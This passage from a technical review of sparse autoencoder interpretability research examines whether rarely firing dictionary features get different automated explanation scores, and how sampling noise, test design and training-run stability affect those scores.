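Their results do allow an indirect comparison. Every dictionary had 64 features active per token, but the widths ranged from 3,072 to 16,384, so the average feature was about five times rarer in the widest dictionaries than in the narrowest. The table shows the average score of the randomly chosen features in each of three width groups.

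| Dictionary width | Models | Average firing frequency | Random excerpts | Harder excerpts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | GPT-2, Pythia-160M | 1 in 48 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| 8,192 to 9,216 | Pythia-1.4B, Gemma 2 2B | 1 in 128 to 1 in 144 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 14,336 to 16,384 | Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 in 224 to 1 in 256 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.11 |

The widest dictionaries score about 0.07 higher than the narrowest when the non-activating text consists of random excerpts, but only about 0.03 higher when it consists of harder excerpts. This is what one would expect if random text makes rarer features look easier to explain.

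This evidence is still weak. The narrowest dictionaries belong to the two smallest language models, so model size may matter more than frequency. A wider dictionary may also contain closer neighbours for each feature, which would make its harder excerpts more difficult than a narrow dictionary's. Even in the widest group, the average feature fires far too often to count as rare.

### How much of the trend could easy snippets explain?

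Paulo and colleagues' 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B beat the 16,000-feature one by 0.04 in detection score. On an even mix of activating and non-activating snippets, a false-flag rate only 0.08 lower would produce that gap, if the scorer recognised the activating snippets equally well. If firings are independent, the average feature fires in about 6% to 12% of 32-token snippets in the narrow dictionary and about 1% to 2% in the wide one. If every description covered twice as much text as it should, features at those average rates would differ in balanced accuracy by 0.03 to 0.06, enough to account for the gap. But most features in both dictionaries are much rarer than the average, and two rare features would differ in balanced accuracy by close to nothing. Easy non-activating snippets are therefore more likely to explain part of the gap than all of it.

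Easy snippets may also have contributed to the trend that Smith and colleagues measured, since their scorer read random text too.

Two results would count against the idea that easy random text causes rare features' higher scores. One is that the scorer falsely flags random snippets equally often for common and rare features, and rare features score higher only because it correctly flags more of their activating snippets. Checking this needs no new snippets, only separate figures for the activating and non-activating items, grouped by firing frequency. The other is that rare features keep their whole advantage when each frequency band is tested against hard non-activating snippets.

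The second test is difficult to run fairly. A rare feature's nearest neighbours may be rare too, in which case a sample of ordinary size will contain few snippets that activate a neighbour but not the feature. Wide dictionaries also tend to split one concept between several features, and it may be impossible to separate these with one-sentence descriptions. A low score would then result from the split, not from a careless description. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to match common and rare features on how similar they are to their neighbours.

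EleutherAI suggested making counterexamples from the activating text, by replacing the activating token with a synonym on which the feature does not fire or by rewriting the words around it. The number of counterexamples available would not depend on how often the feature or its neighbours appear in the sample. In the schooner sentence, for example, "twelve knots" could become "twelve miles an hour", and a scorer given the explanation "text about ships and sailing" would wrongly predict that the feature fires on the new version.

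## Do scores of rare features improve with more text and more examples?

The measured improvement is small. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer 40 examples of each feature instead of 10, median scores rose by 0.03, and 60 examples did no better than 40. But every feature in that experiment fired often enough to supply another 100 examples for scoring, so the experiment tested the effect of having fewer examples only on fairly common features. Paulo and colleagues did not collect more text for rare features and rescore them.

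### Sampling error spreads scores out

A test on n independent activating snippets estimates a scorer's recall t with a standard error of √(t(1 − t)/n). The table applies this formula to a feature whose true recall is 0.8.

| Activating snippets tested | Standard error of recall | Chance that measured recall is 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 38% |
| 20 | 0.09 | 21% |
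| 50 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.6% |

The average measured recall is 0.8 in every row. Testing a rare feature on few snippets therefore makes its score unreliable but does not lower the mean over many such features. Scores that are ratios, such as F1, are a slight exception. With five activating and five non-activating snippets and a false-flag rate of 0.05, the F1 score averages about 0.01 too low.

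The extra spread matters when selecting individual features. If rare and common features all have a true recall of 0.8, those that measure 0.9 or more will be almost entirely rare features that scored high by chance. A list of the worst features will likewise fill with rare features that scored low by chance. For the same reason, a paper that reports the share of features above some cutoff, instead of the mean, can show a trend with frequency that comes only from noise.

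### How many examples the explainer needs

A shortage of examples increases sampling error in the test. It can also make the description itself worse, because an explainer that sees too few examples may miss the pattern.

Paulo and colleagues measured this on more than 500 features from the 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, changing only the number of examples the explainer read. The table gives median scores. The embedding score in the last column uses a small model, instead of a language model as judge, to turn the description and each snippet into vectors. The score is the area under the ROC curve for classifying snippets as activating by the similarity between their vectors and the description's.

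| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The middle half of the scores spans about 0.2 in fuzzing and detection, so with 500 features each median is uncertain by about 0.01. Differences between neighbouring rows could easily be noise, and only the rise from 10 to 40 examples is fairly clear. Low-scoring features seem to gain the most. Between 10 and 40 examples, the lower quartile rose by 0.05 in both fuzzing and detection, while the upper quartile rose by 0.01 in fuzzing and 0.03 in detection.

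The choice of explainer mattered more than the number of examples. Replacing Llama 3.1 70B with the 8B version lowered the median scores to 0.70 in both fuzzing and detection. Descriptions that people wrote for 100 features scored 0.75 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, about the same as the larger model's. Changing the length of the snippets had little effect.

If rare features behave like the ones in this test, having only ten examples would lower a feature's score by about 0.03. The experiment doesn't cover features with fewer than ten examples, whose scores could drop much more.

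Having too few examples lowers rare features' scores, so it cannot explain why Smith and colleagues found higher scores for rarer features. If their rare features had too few examples, more text would probably have made the trend steeper.

### Forty examples of a rare feature and of a common one

The same 40 examples cover very different shares of what a feature does:

| Firing frequency | Expected firings in 10 million tokens | Share covered by 40 examples |
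|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 50 | 80% |

For a feature with one simple pattern, the share of its firings that the explainer sees hardly matters. Forty random examples out of a million show the pattern about as well as 40 out of 200. The share matters when a feature has minor uses. Suppose that 2% of the firings of the *knots* feature are in weather reports. If the feature fires 10,000 times, there is a 45% chance that 40 random examples include no weather report. If it fires 50 times, and one of those is in a weather report, the chance is 20%. The explainer sees nearly everything the rarer feature does in the sample, though more text might reveal other uses.

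The difference between rare and common features is larger if the explainer reads only the strongest examples. The strongest 40 examples cover most of the strength range of a feature with 50 firings, but only the extreme top of the range for a feature with a million. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the strongest examples had median scores of 0.73 in fuzzing and 0.72 in detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for random examples and 0.77 and 0.74 for examples spread evenly over the strength range. Embedding scores were instead highest for the strongest examples, at 0.70, compared with 0.66 for random examples and 0.68 for evenly spread ones.

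Showing the explainer only the strongest examples should therefore lower the fuzzing and detection scores of common features by a few hundredths and barely change those of the rarest, which would make rare features look slightly better by comparison. Smith and colleagues also gave the explainer examples from each part of the strength range, so this effect is probably weak in their data.

Using most of a rare feature's firings also makes leakage more likely, meaning that test snippets come from documents the explainer has already partly read. If a feature's 100 firings come from four documents, 25 in each, and the explainer reads 40 of them at random, nearly every remaining snippet comes from a document it has partly read. If a feature has 10,000 firings, two in each of 5,000 documents, and the explainer again reads 40, only about 0.4% of the remaining snippets do.

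Keeping each document entirely on one side of the split would remove most of this leakage. Copied text, such as a licence notice that appears word for word on a hundred websites, would still leak unless a researcher found and deleted it. Paulo and colleagues report no test of the leakage, so its size is unknown. Leakage is one of the few ways that too little text could raise a rare feature's score.

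### Scores on better-matched text

Researchers can also get more firings by choosing text closer to a dictionary's training data. This tests whether features that look rare in one text collection still lower the average score once they have enough examples.

Paulo and colleagues found no sign that scores of rare features improve with more text and more examples. The median detection score was 0.74 (0.63–0.85) on RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 (0.67–0.85) on the Pile, which is closer to the training data. The embedding score was 0.67 on RedPajama-v2 and 0.69 on the Pile. They concluded that features that still fire on RedPajama-v2 are about as interpretable there as on the Pile.

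The comparison may also show that some of the features with enough firings only on the Pile score better than chance. The share of features with fewer than 200 firings was half as large on the Pile as on RedPajama-v2, so roughly 18% of the features with enough firings on the Pile would have had too few on RedPajama-v2. If all of those scored 0.5, no better than guessing, the Pile's median would have been about 0.05 lower than RedPajama-v2's instead of 0.02 higher. This reasoning holds only if the researchers drew their test features separately from those that qualified on each collection. If they scored one fixed set on both, the result describes only features that fired often enough on both.

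A second study, by Van der Ben and colleagues, found a similar pattern for detection in features of Pythia-160M. The mean detection score was 0.66 on the Pile, 0.67 on both C4 and Wikipedia, and 0.69 on source code, which resembles the training data least. The mean simulation score, by contrast, fell from 0.71 on the Pile to 0.57 on code.

The kind of text also affects what the explainer writes. One Pythia feature got a description about bacterial species and infection on the Pile, and one about computer viruses on source code. The two descriptions had similar simulation scores, 0.87 and 0.79. The feature may respond to a broader idea of a virus or infection that neither sample showed in full. A larger sample of the same kind of text might not have helped either explainer.

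### Scoring the same feature again

Average scores can stay steady while the scores of individual features change almost completely. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, by changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They compared the four collections of text, five random draws of examples, two explainer models, three paraphrases of each description and three dictionary designs.

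The four scores are simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each sequence expresses the description, and the score is high if the feature fires most strongly on the sequences that express it. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

The table gives the intraclass correlation for each score. A value near 1 means a feature keeps its score when the draw or the text changes. A value near zero, or slightly below it, means a feature's score in one run does not help predict its score in the next.

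| Score | New draw, Pythia | New draw, Apertus | New text, Pythia | New text, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Purity | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

All 16 values are below 0.5, which the researchers consider poor. A low value after a change of text isn't necessarily an error, because a feature for legal terms may really be clearer in one collection than in another. That can't explain a low value when a new sample is drawn from the same text.

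The researchers attribute the variation in scores mainly to the sequences used for testing, not to the wording of the descriptions. When they paraphrased a description and tested it on the same sequences, its scores correlated with the original's at 0.82 to 0.93 for detection and simulation. The correlation was only 0.24 to 0.27 for fuzzing, so fuzzing scores seem to depend on phrasing as well. One Pythia feature got nearly identical descriptions in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

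The small number of test sequences is enough to explain the result for detection. Each test had ten activating and ten non-activating sequences. For a mean score of 0.61, typical of the Pythia draws, the sampling error on 20 independent items is at least 0.065. The scores of different features within a draw had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06, so noise alone could account for all the differences between features. Averaging over about 240 features reduces this noise to about 0.004, so the mean detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws while the ranking of features changed.

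The means were not steady for every score:

| Mean score over five draws | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.61 to 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | 0.53 to 0.54 | 0.52 to 0.53 |
| Purity | 0.30 to 0.62 | 0.28 to 0.61 |
| Simulation | −0.12 to 0.52 | −0.13 to 0.46 |

Independent noise in each feature can't move the mean of more than 150 features by half a point, so something must have affected all the features in a draw at once. The third draw had the highest mean simulation score for both models (0.52 and 0.46), and the fifth had the lowest (−0.12 and −0.13). A shared random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's list of examples could produce this pattern, though the researchers do not discuss it. These shifts also lower the intraclass correlation for simulation and purity, so it overstates how much the features' ranking changed.

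However, the ranking of the features changed between draws. The researchers compared the ten best features in one draw with the ten best in another and divided the overlap by the overlap expected by chance. For simulation, the ratio was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, so the lists agreed no better than random ones. For detection, it was 1.0 on Apertus and 2.1 on Pythia, but even 2.1 means that two lists of ten share only about one feature.

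The procedure may be part of the trouble with simulation. The researchers describe predictions for every token, but the prompt they print calls for one number per text. If each score is a correlation over about ten numbers, its standard error is roughly 0.33 when the true correlation is near zero.

The researchers also compared the sources of variation. On Pythia, random draws account for 50% of the variation in simulation scores in the appendix and 59% in the main text. The share for dictionary design also differs (2% in the appendix, "less than 7%" in the main text). In both versions, the pipeline choices together account for more variation than dictionary design for every score. The exact shares deserve little weight because the comparison is of four sources with one, and the estimates come from experiments that only partly overlap.

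None of these scores is split by firing frequency. The appendices give only the number of features with at least one activating example and the number with ten. The average feature fires on 1 token in 102 in the Pythia dictionary and 1 in 410 in the Apertus one. That is far too often to count as rare, and the filters probably removed the rarer features. Scores can therefore be this unstable even for common features if each test uses only ten activating sequences.

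More examples would make scores more reliable. If one draw has reliability r, the average of k independent draws has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Detection scores on Pythia, where r = 0.18, would need 14 draws to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability. On Apertus, where r = 0.07, they would need 40. Fourteen draws of ten sequences require 140 activating sequences, which only common features can supply.

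Noise from a single draw would weaken the measured correlation between scores and frequency. If frequency is known exactly, the measured correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of r. At the same r of 0.18, a true correlation of −0.5 between frequency and detection score would show up as about −0.2.

Some test sequences may also have leaked into the explainer's input in this study. By default the explainer reads each feature's ten strongest sequences, and the appendix lists the ten strongest as the activating half of the detection test, although the researchers elsewhere call the test sequences held out. If the two sets overlap, the detection scores are somewhat too high, but they can't be far off, because their means are only between 0.60 and 0.70.

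### Dictionaries for specialised text

Leaving out most of the text that doesn't contain a rare concept also makes the concept more frequent. The name of an uncommon disease might appear once in several million words of web text but once every few thousand words in medical exam questions. A dictionary trained on medical text can have more features for medicine, and those features will have more examples.

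O'Neill and colleagues trained their medical dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 questions and answers. These dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance in the model's activations on medical text than the general Gemma Scope dictionaries. The researchers also report higher F1 scores for their features in detection and fuzzing.

More examples per concept could explain some of that advantage, but so could the way they ran the comparison. Apart from the effect of the 250-example minimum, they scored both sets of features on the medical text that had trained their own dictionaries. Their plot of the scores also lists two dictionary widths, 65,000 and 32,000 features, and width affects scores.

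The example features suggest that specialised subjects can score as well as ordinary words. The features for infectious mononucleosis and the femur both have an F1 of 1.00, and the one for taste sensations has 0.94. In Gemma Scope, the feature for "get" and its variants has 0.99 and the one for "often" has 0.98. The ten medical features listed and the nine general ones both average 0.95. The researchers picked these features because they were clear, so the averages don't describe either dictionary as a whole.

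The non-activating snippets also came from medical text. This probably makes the test harder for a disease feature than random web pages would, since a vague description such as "medical conditions" would fit many of the snippets. It would make little difference for the "often" feature. The high scores of the disease features are therefore somewhat more impressive.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) continued training a general dictionary instead of training a new one. They were responding to Templeton and colleagues' observation that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary of about a billion features. For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens from arXiv papers and searched a large collection of web text for similar passages, collecting 13.9 million tokens. They then trained a 16,384-feature dictionary for Gemma 2B further on those passages.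 The best search methods compared the meaning of passages or estimated how much each one would influence the training. Searching by keywords alone worked less well, especially on physics text in a different format.

The specialised dictionary, trained on the retrieved passages, covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in the physics text than one trained further on the general collection. Many of the extra tokens were physics terms. The researchers measured coverage at each token frequency, counting a token as covered if it was among the ten that at least one feature most strongly promotes in the model's output.

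In the study that aimed most directly at rare concepts, training a dictionary on more text about them improved its coverage but not its features' explanation scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a description from each feature's ten strongest examples, then used it to judge five activating and five non-activating examples. Features from this specialised dictionary had F1 scores no better than those from the dictionary trained further on general text.

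Scores rose only when the researchers also changed the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over N examples. Tilted training minimises

(1/t) · log( (1/N) Σ e^(t·Lᵢ) )

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. When t is very large, the examples that the dictionary rebuilds worst dominate the sum, and it approaches the largest single loss. Muhamed and colleagues used values of t up to a billion. The tilted dictionaries covered still more of the rare tokens and had higher F1 scores than both of the others.

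However, the tilt made features broader, so they fired on more tokens than those of the ordinary specialised dictionary, and the researchers think this is why they were easier to explain. If so, the trend is the opposite of the one Smith and colleagues measured. The two results may not conflict, because tilting changes what the features represent as well as how often they fire. The scores are also very noisy because each uses five activating examples, and a scorer that accepts every example in such a test gets an F1 of 0.67.

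The extra features can be useful even when explanation scores are low or unchanged. In a separate experiment, the researchers used dictionaries for the small model Pythia-70M to remove gender information from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. They trained the specialised dictionaries without the tilt, on 8 million tokens retrieved using only five example biographies. The classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst was 88.5% with the specialised dictionaries and 76.0% with the general ones.

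Both specialised approaches change the dictionary along with the text, so neither shows whether an existing rare feature would score better with more examples. To help find out, a researcher could keep the dictionary fixed and use the search method from the physics experiment to find text similar to the few snippets on which the feature fires. The search would mostly return passages that resemble those snippets, though, so it would probably miss other uses of the feature.

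## Are rare features less well defined, whatever the scoring method?

Among features common enough to test, the rarer ones do not look noticeably worse when researchers test them without written explanations. The only kind of test that covers the very rarest features compares separate training runs, and the rarest features are the ones that other runs most often fail to find.

An explanation score depends on the quality of the feature, the description and the scorer. Tests that skip the description or judge the feature directly come closer to measuring the feature alone.

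### Does a feature fire on new text of the same kind?

To measure a feature's sensitivity, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 shortened examples of text that activated the feature, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for new samples that kept what the examples had in common and varied only where the examples did. Sensitivity is the share of ten new samples that activated the feature.

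For the *knots* feature, the model might write "the ferry held fifteen knots against the tide" and "gusts reached sixty knots on the ridge". If the feature fires on eight of ten such sentences, its sensitivity is 0.8. This is roughly the precision that a perfect description would have on sentences written by the model.

Tian and colleagues left out written descriptions because, in early trials, adding one made the new text less likely to activate the feature. They attributed this to the descriptions being too general or imprecise.

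A low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable text. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare samples with a feature's real examples without knowing where each sample came from. Of 62 generated samples that had failed to activate their feature, the raters called 79% indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating snippets. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. The check covered only features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, so it doesn't show how well the method works on features that are hard to describe. A smaller problem is that about 30% of the generated samples had five or fewer tokens before the word meant to activate the feature, and these samples failed more often.

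The main test of frequency used 2,061 features from a dictionary of 1 million features for Gemma 2 2B. Sensitivity had a correlation of −0.06 with firing frequency and 0.24 with explanation score. The standard error is about 0.02, so the −0.06 is probably not due to chance. But frequency accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in sensitivity, and the negative sign means that rarer features were very slightly more sensitive.

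Noise is unlikely to be masking a strong trend. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.86, about the average for dictionaries this wide, would fire on five or fewer of ten samples less than 1% of the time. Among the 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on five or fewer, and 23 of those fired on two or fewer. Features therefore differ a lot in sensitivity, and frequency predicts almost none of the difference.

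The filters are a bigger concern because they removed 79% of features, most of which had failed the truncation check, and that check measures something close to sensitivity. If rare features fail it more often than common ones, the remaining features could show no trend even though the whole dictionary has one.

### Wider dictionaries have less sensitive features

Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries with 1 million. It also fell as width increased in the seven SAEBench designs. Wider dictionaries have rarer features, so rarity could have caused the fall.

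The reweighting that Tian and colleagues used to test this gave every dictionary the same frequency distribution, the average over all of them. An invented example with two frequency bands shows how this works:

| | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of features that are common | 60% | 30% |
| Share that are rare | 40% | 70% |
| Sensitivity of common features | 0.92 | 0.84 |
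| Sensitivity of rare features | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Plain average | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Average reweighted to 45% common, 55% rare | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Average sensitivity still declined with dictionary width after reweighting for firing frequency, so rarity does not fully explain the decline. On average, a feature in a dictionary of 1 million features is less sensitive than an equally frequent feature in a dictionary of 65,000.

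One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. A general feature such as "math" stops firing on text about algebra once the dictionary has a separate algebra feature, because training rewards fewer active features. Wider dictionaries have more specific features, so their general features should miss more of the text they describe. If absorption is the main cause, it mostly lowers the sensitivity of general features, which usually fire more often.

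This also helps explain why explanation scores rise with autoencoder width while sensitivity falls. Random non-activating snippets rarely include text on which a feature should fire but doesn't, so a detection test misses most of these failures.

### Picking out the snippet that doesn't belong

Intruder detection, the odd-one-out test by Paulo and Belrose, measures whether a feature's examples have anything in common. Four snippets activate the feature, all within the same tenth of its strength range, and a fifth, the intruder, comes from text that activates other features. The activating tokens are marked, as are a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. Random guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time.

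The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, and averaged 65%. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in nearly the same order (Spearman correlation 0.85), but it scored somewhat lower than the people on most of them. Two human judges agreed with each other about as well (0.87) on a set of 40 features.

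The model's intruder scores correlated at 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores for the same features. Features that score well without a description therefore tend to score well with one, but the description and the scorer still add much variation.

Paulo and Belrose did not compare intruder scores with firing frequency. With 56 features, the standard error of a correlation would be about 0.13, so they could have detected only a strong trend.

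The design may also flatter some rare features, for two reasons:

- The intruder is unrelated text, so it is as easy to reject as a random non-activating snippet.
- A rare feature's four activating snippets may come from the same page, and a judge could then find the intruder without recognising what the feature responds to.

The researchers also tried a test that needs less compute, in which a small embedding model checks whether activating snippets resemble each other more than they resemble other text. Its scores were mostly close to chance, and their correlation with the human intruder scores was only 0.48. The researchers suspect that the embeddings reflect a snippet's overall content and are little affected by the marked tokens.

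### Predicting firing from the whole text

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) mainly use features to search and compare collections of text. In an appendix, they trained a classifier to predict whether a feature fires on a text, using the text's embedding (a list of numbers that summarises its content). They grouped the features into logarithmic bins by firing frequency and measured how predictable the features in each bin were.

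Their measure was normalised average precision. Average precision summarises a classifier's precision over all possible cutoffs. Without normalising, random guessing would score 0.1 for a feature that fires on a tenth of texts and 0.001 for one that fires on a thousandth. Normalising corrects for this difference in chance level but not for the false flags that outnumber the true ones when a feature is rare, so comparing features within a bin is safer than comparing bins.

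Predictability varied within every bin, so two equally rare features can differ in how closely they follow the content of a text. Frequency is therefore not the only influence, but average predictability could still differ between bins.

The test works better for features that represent topics than for features that represent particular words. A feature for the word "often" has a clear meaning, but a summary of a text's content gives little hint of whether the word appears. Rare features also provide few positive examples for training the classifier. A feature that fires on 1 text in 10,000 fires on only about ten texts in a collection of 100,000. Low predictability in the rarest bins could therefore come from a lack of training examples.

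### Is a low score the feature's fault or the explainer's?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people trace bad explanations to their source using DECODE, a visual tool that shows 20 activating snippets for each feature, descriptions from three explainer models, and each description's fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours using it on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. Each researcher gave final labels to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest.

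The main categories are features with good explanations, features whose examples have no common pattern ("noisy activation"), and features with a pattern that the explainers missed. A fourth category covers pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily ("incoherent splitting").

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy activation | 43% | 45% | 46% |
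| Pattern missed by the explainers | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Incoherent splitting | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

By these figures, poor scores are due to the feature far more often than to the explainer. If that also held for rare features, better explainers and more examples would improve few of their scores. But Kim and colleagues did not break the results down by firing frequency.

The percentages are also rough, because the classifier assigned nearly all the labels. One of the researchers, helped by Claude Opus 4.8, relabelled 233 of the hand-labelled features as a reference. The experts' hand labels had a macro-F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 against this reference, and the classifier's labels had a macro-F1 of 0.23 to 0.29. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged equally over the five categories (missed patterns count as two, one for wording and one for context).

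DECODE has no category for a scorer's mistakes, but one comparison bears on them. While the experts mostly ignored the scores, Kim and colleagues also labelled every feature using only the tool's default cutoffs. This rule labelled 10% of the noisy features as noisy and 58% as well explained. The cutoff for the average explanation score was a lenient 0.35, but many features with no pattern according to the reference must still have scored above it.

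Sorting the existing labels by firing frequency would not show whether rare features are less well defined. The classifier's inputs include statistics about each feature's activations, and if frequency is one of them, the labels could vary with frequency for that reason alone. A person who reads only activating text would probably call many dense (frequently firing) features noisy even when they have a function, such as the alphabet features that Sun and colleagues found, which affect the first letter of the next token. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features defined by their effect on the model's output may need their own category.

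### How rare a feature can these tests reach?

Tests without explanations need fewer examples, so they could in principle cover rarer features than the usual pipeline. The table gives the lowest firing frequency at which a feature is expected to supply enough examples in 10 million tokens, counting each firing as a separate example.

| Test | Activating examples needed | Lowest frequency in 10 million tokens |
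|---|---|---|
| Explanation and detection, Paulo and colleagues | 140 | 1 in 71,000 |
| Intruder detection | 40 (four from each tenth of the strength range) | 1 in 250,000 |
| DECODE | 20 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Sensitivity | 15 | 1 in 670,000 |

Forty examples is the bare minimum for intruder detection, because each tenth of the strength range then has only one possible set of four snippets. Tian and colleagues used a smaller sample, so their actual limit was a firing rate of about 1 in 133,000.

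### Do other training runs find the same feature?

Researchers can train two dictionaries on the same data from different random starting weights, then compare feature directions to check whether a feature in one has a counterpart in the other. This comparison needs no example texts, so it works even for a feature that never fires in the sample.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize their average similarity. It counts a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in no other.

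They then counted firings over 10 million tokens. The features that fired least often were found by only one run, and those that fired most often were found by all nine. But between these extremes, many features found by a single run fired more often than features found by all nine, and the average frequency appeared to fall as similarity rose.

Features found by more runs had higher detection scores on average. But many features found by only one run also scored well, so a feature can be easy to explain and still be missing from most training runs. For example, a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.87 in one dictionary, while its closest match in the other dictionary had a vague description and scored 0.56.

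In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similar decoder direction. About 10% of features were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5% of the other dictionaries. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95%.

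Using the SAEBench pipeline, they found that perfect detection scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. The gap was smaller at a threshold of 0.7, which roughly 77% of stable features and 64% of unstable ones exceeded, based on the counts they report.

Among features that scored above 0.7, descriptions of unstable features also used the word "substring" more often than those of stable features (39% against 11%) and "phrase" less often (4% against 32%). Typical unstable features fire on words that begin with "Tro" or contain "wr". Such patterns may be harder for a scorer to apply because language models read tokens, not letters.

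### Does firing frequency explain the gap?

Stable features scored better and also fired more often, on 0.44% of tokens on average compared with 0.18% for unstable features. Frequency is still unlikely to be the main reason for their higher scores.

Neither group is rare. The average unstable feature fires on about 1 token in 560, or 3,600 times in the 2 million tokens that Gerasimov and colleagues took their examples from. A shortage of text could affect the rarest unstable features, but not typical ones.

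The mix of test snippets doesn't explain the gap either. With SAEBench's usual mix, a scorer that always answered no would get about 0.69 on the average unstable feature and 0.65 on the average stable one, which favours the unstable group. Gerasimov and colleagues' appendix instead lists twelve chosen snippets and two random ones. With that mix, a scorer that always answered yes would get about 0.86 or 0.87 for both groups.

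If frequency affected scores here as Smith and colleagues measured, the unstable features should have scored higher than the stable ones. Their lower scores suggest that stability matters separately from frequency, and that a difference in frequency may even make the gap in scores look smaller than it otherwise would.

This evidence is indirect, because Gerasimov and colleagues did not compare detection scores at equal frequency. They did allow for frequency when they tested how much the dictionary depends on each group. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, which at the average frequencies removes about 1.6 times as many firings. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions, so unstable features matter less even after allowing for how rarely they fire.

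Matching features on frequency can also mislead. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a frequency-matched comparison of stable and unstable protein features found no difference, because the matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no feature had a clear meaning. A better design would compare the two groups within each of several frequency bands.

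Some similarity measures vary with firing frequency even when the features are unrelated. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) compared the features of a compact type of dictionary with those of ordinary ones using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. It counted a feature as new if its best overlap was below 0.1. Two unrelated features that each fire on a share p of tokens overlap by about p/(2 − p). That is 0.005 if they fire on 1% of tokens and 0.18 if they fire on 30%, so two dense features can count as a match by chance.

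Mendoza-Smith tested for this by replacing each feature's firings with an equal number of firings at random positions. Between 97% and 100% of these random patterns counted as new, compared with 60% to 85% of the real features. The new features typically fired on 0.8% to 1.0% of tokens and the clearly matched ones on 2.5% or more, but part of that difference comes from the measure. The two studies of training runs avoid this problem because they compare directions rather than firings.

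### Why the rarest features may not reappear

A feature that doesn't recur in other runs may still be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs span much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differ. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a two-dimensional plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run but divided the plane differently each time. Dense features show a similar pattern, so an arbitrary choice of axes can affect both ends of the frequency range.

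A feature with a clear description may still be poorly defined. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, but features could still get high detection scores.

Too little training is another possible cause. The share of unstable features fell as Gerasimov and colleagues trained on more text, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

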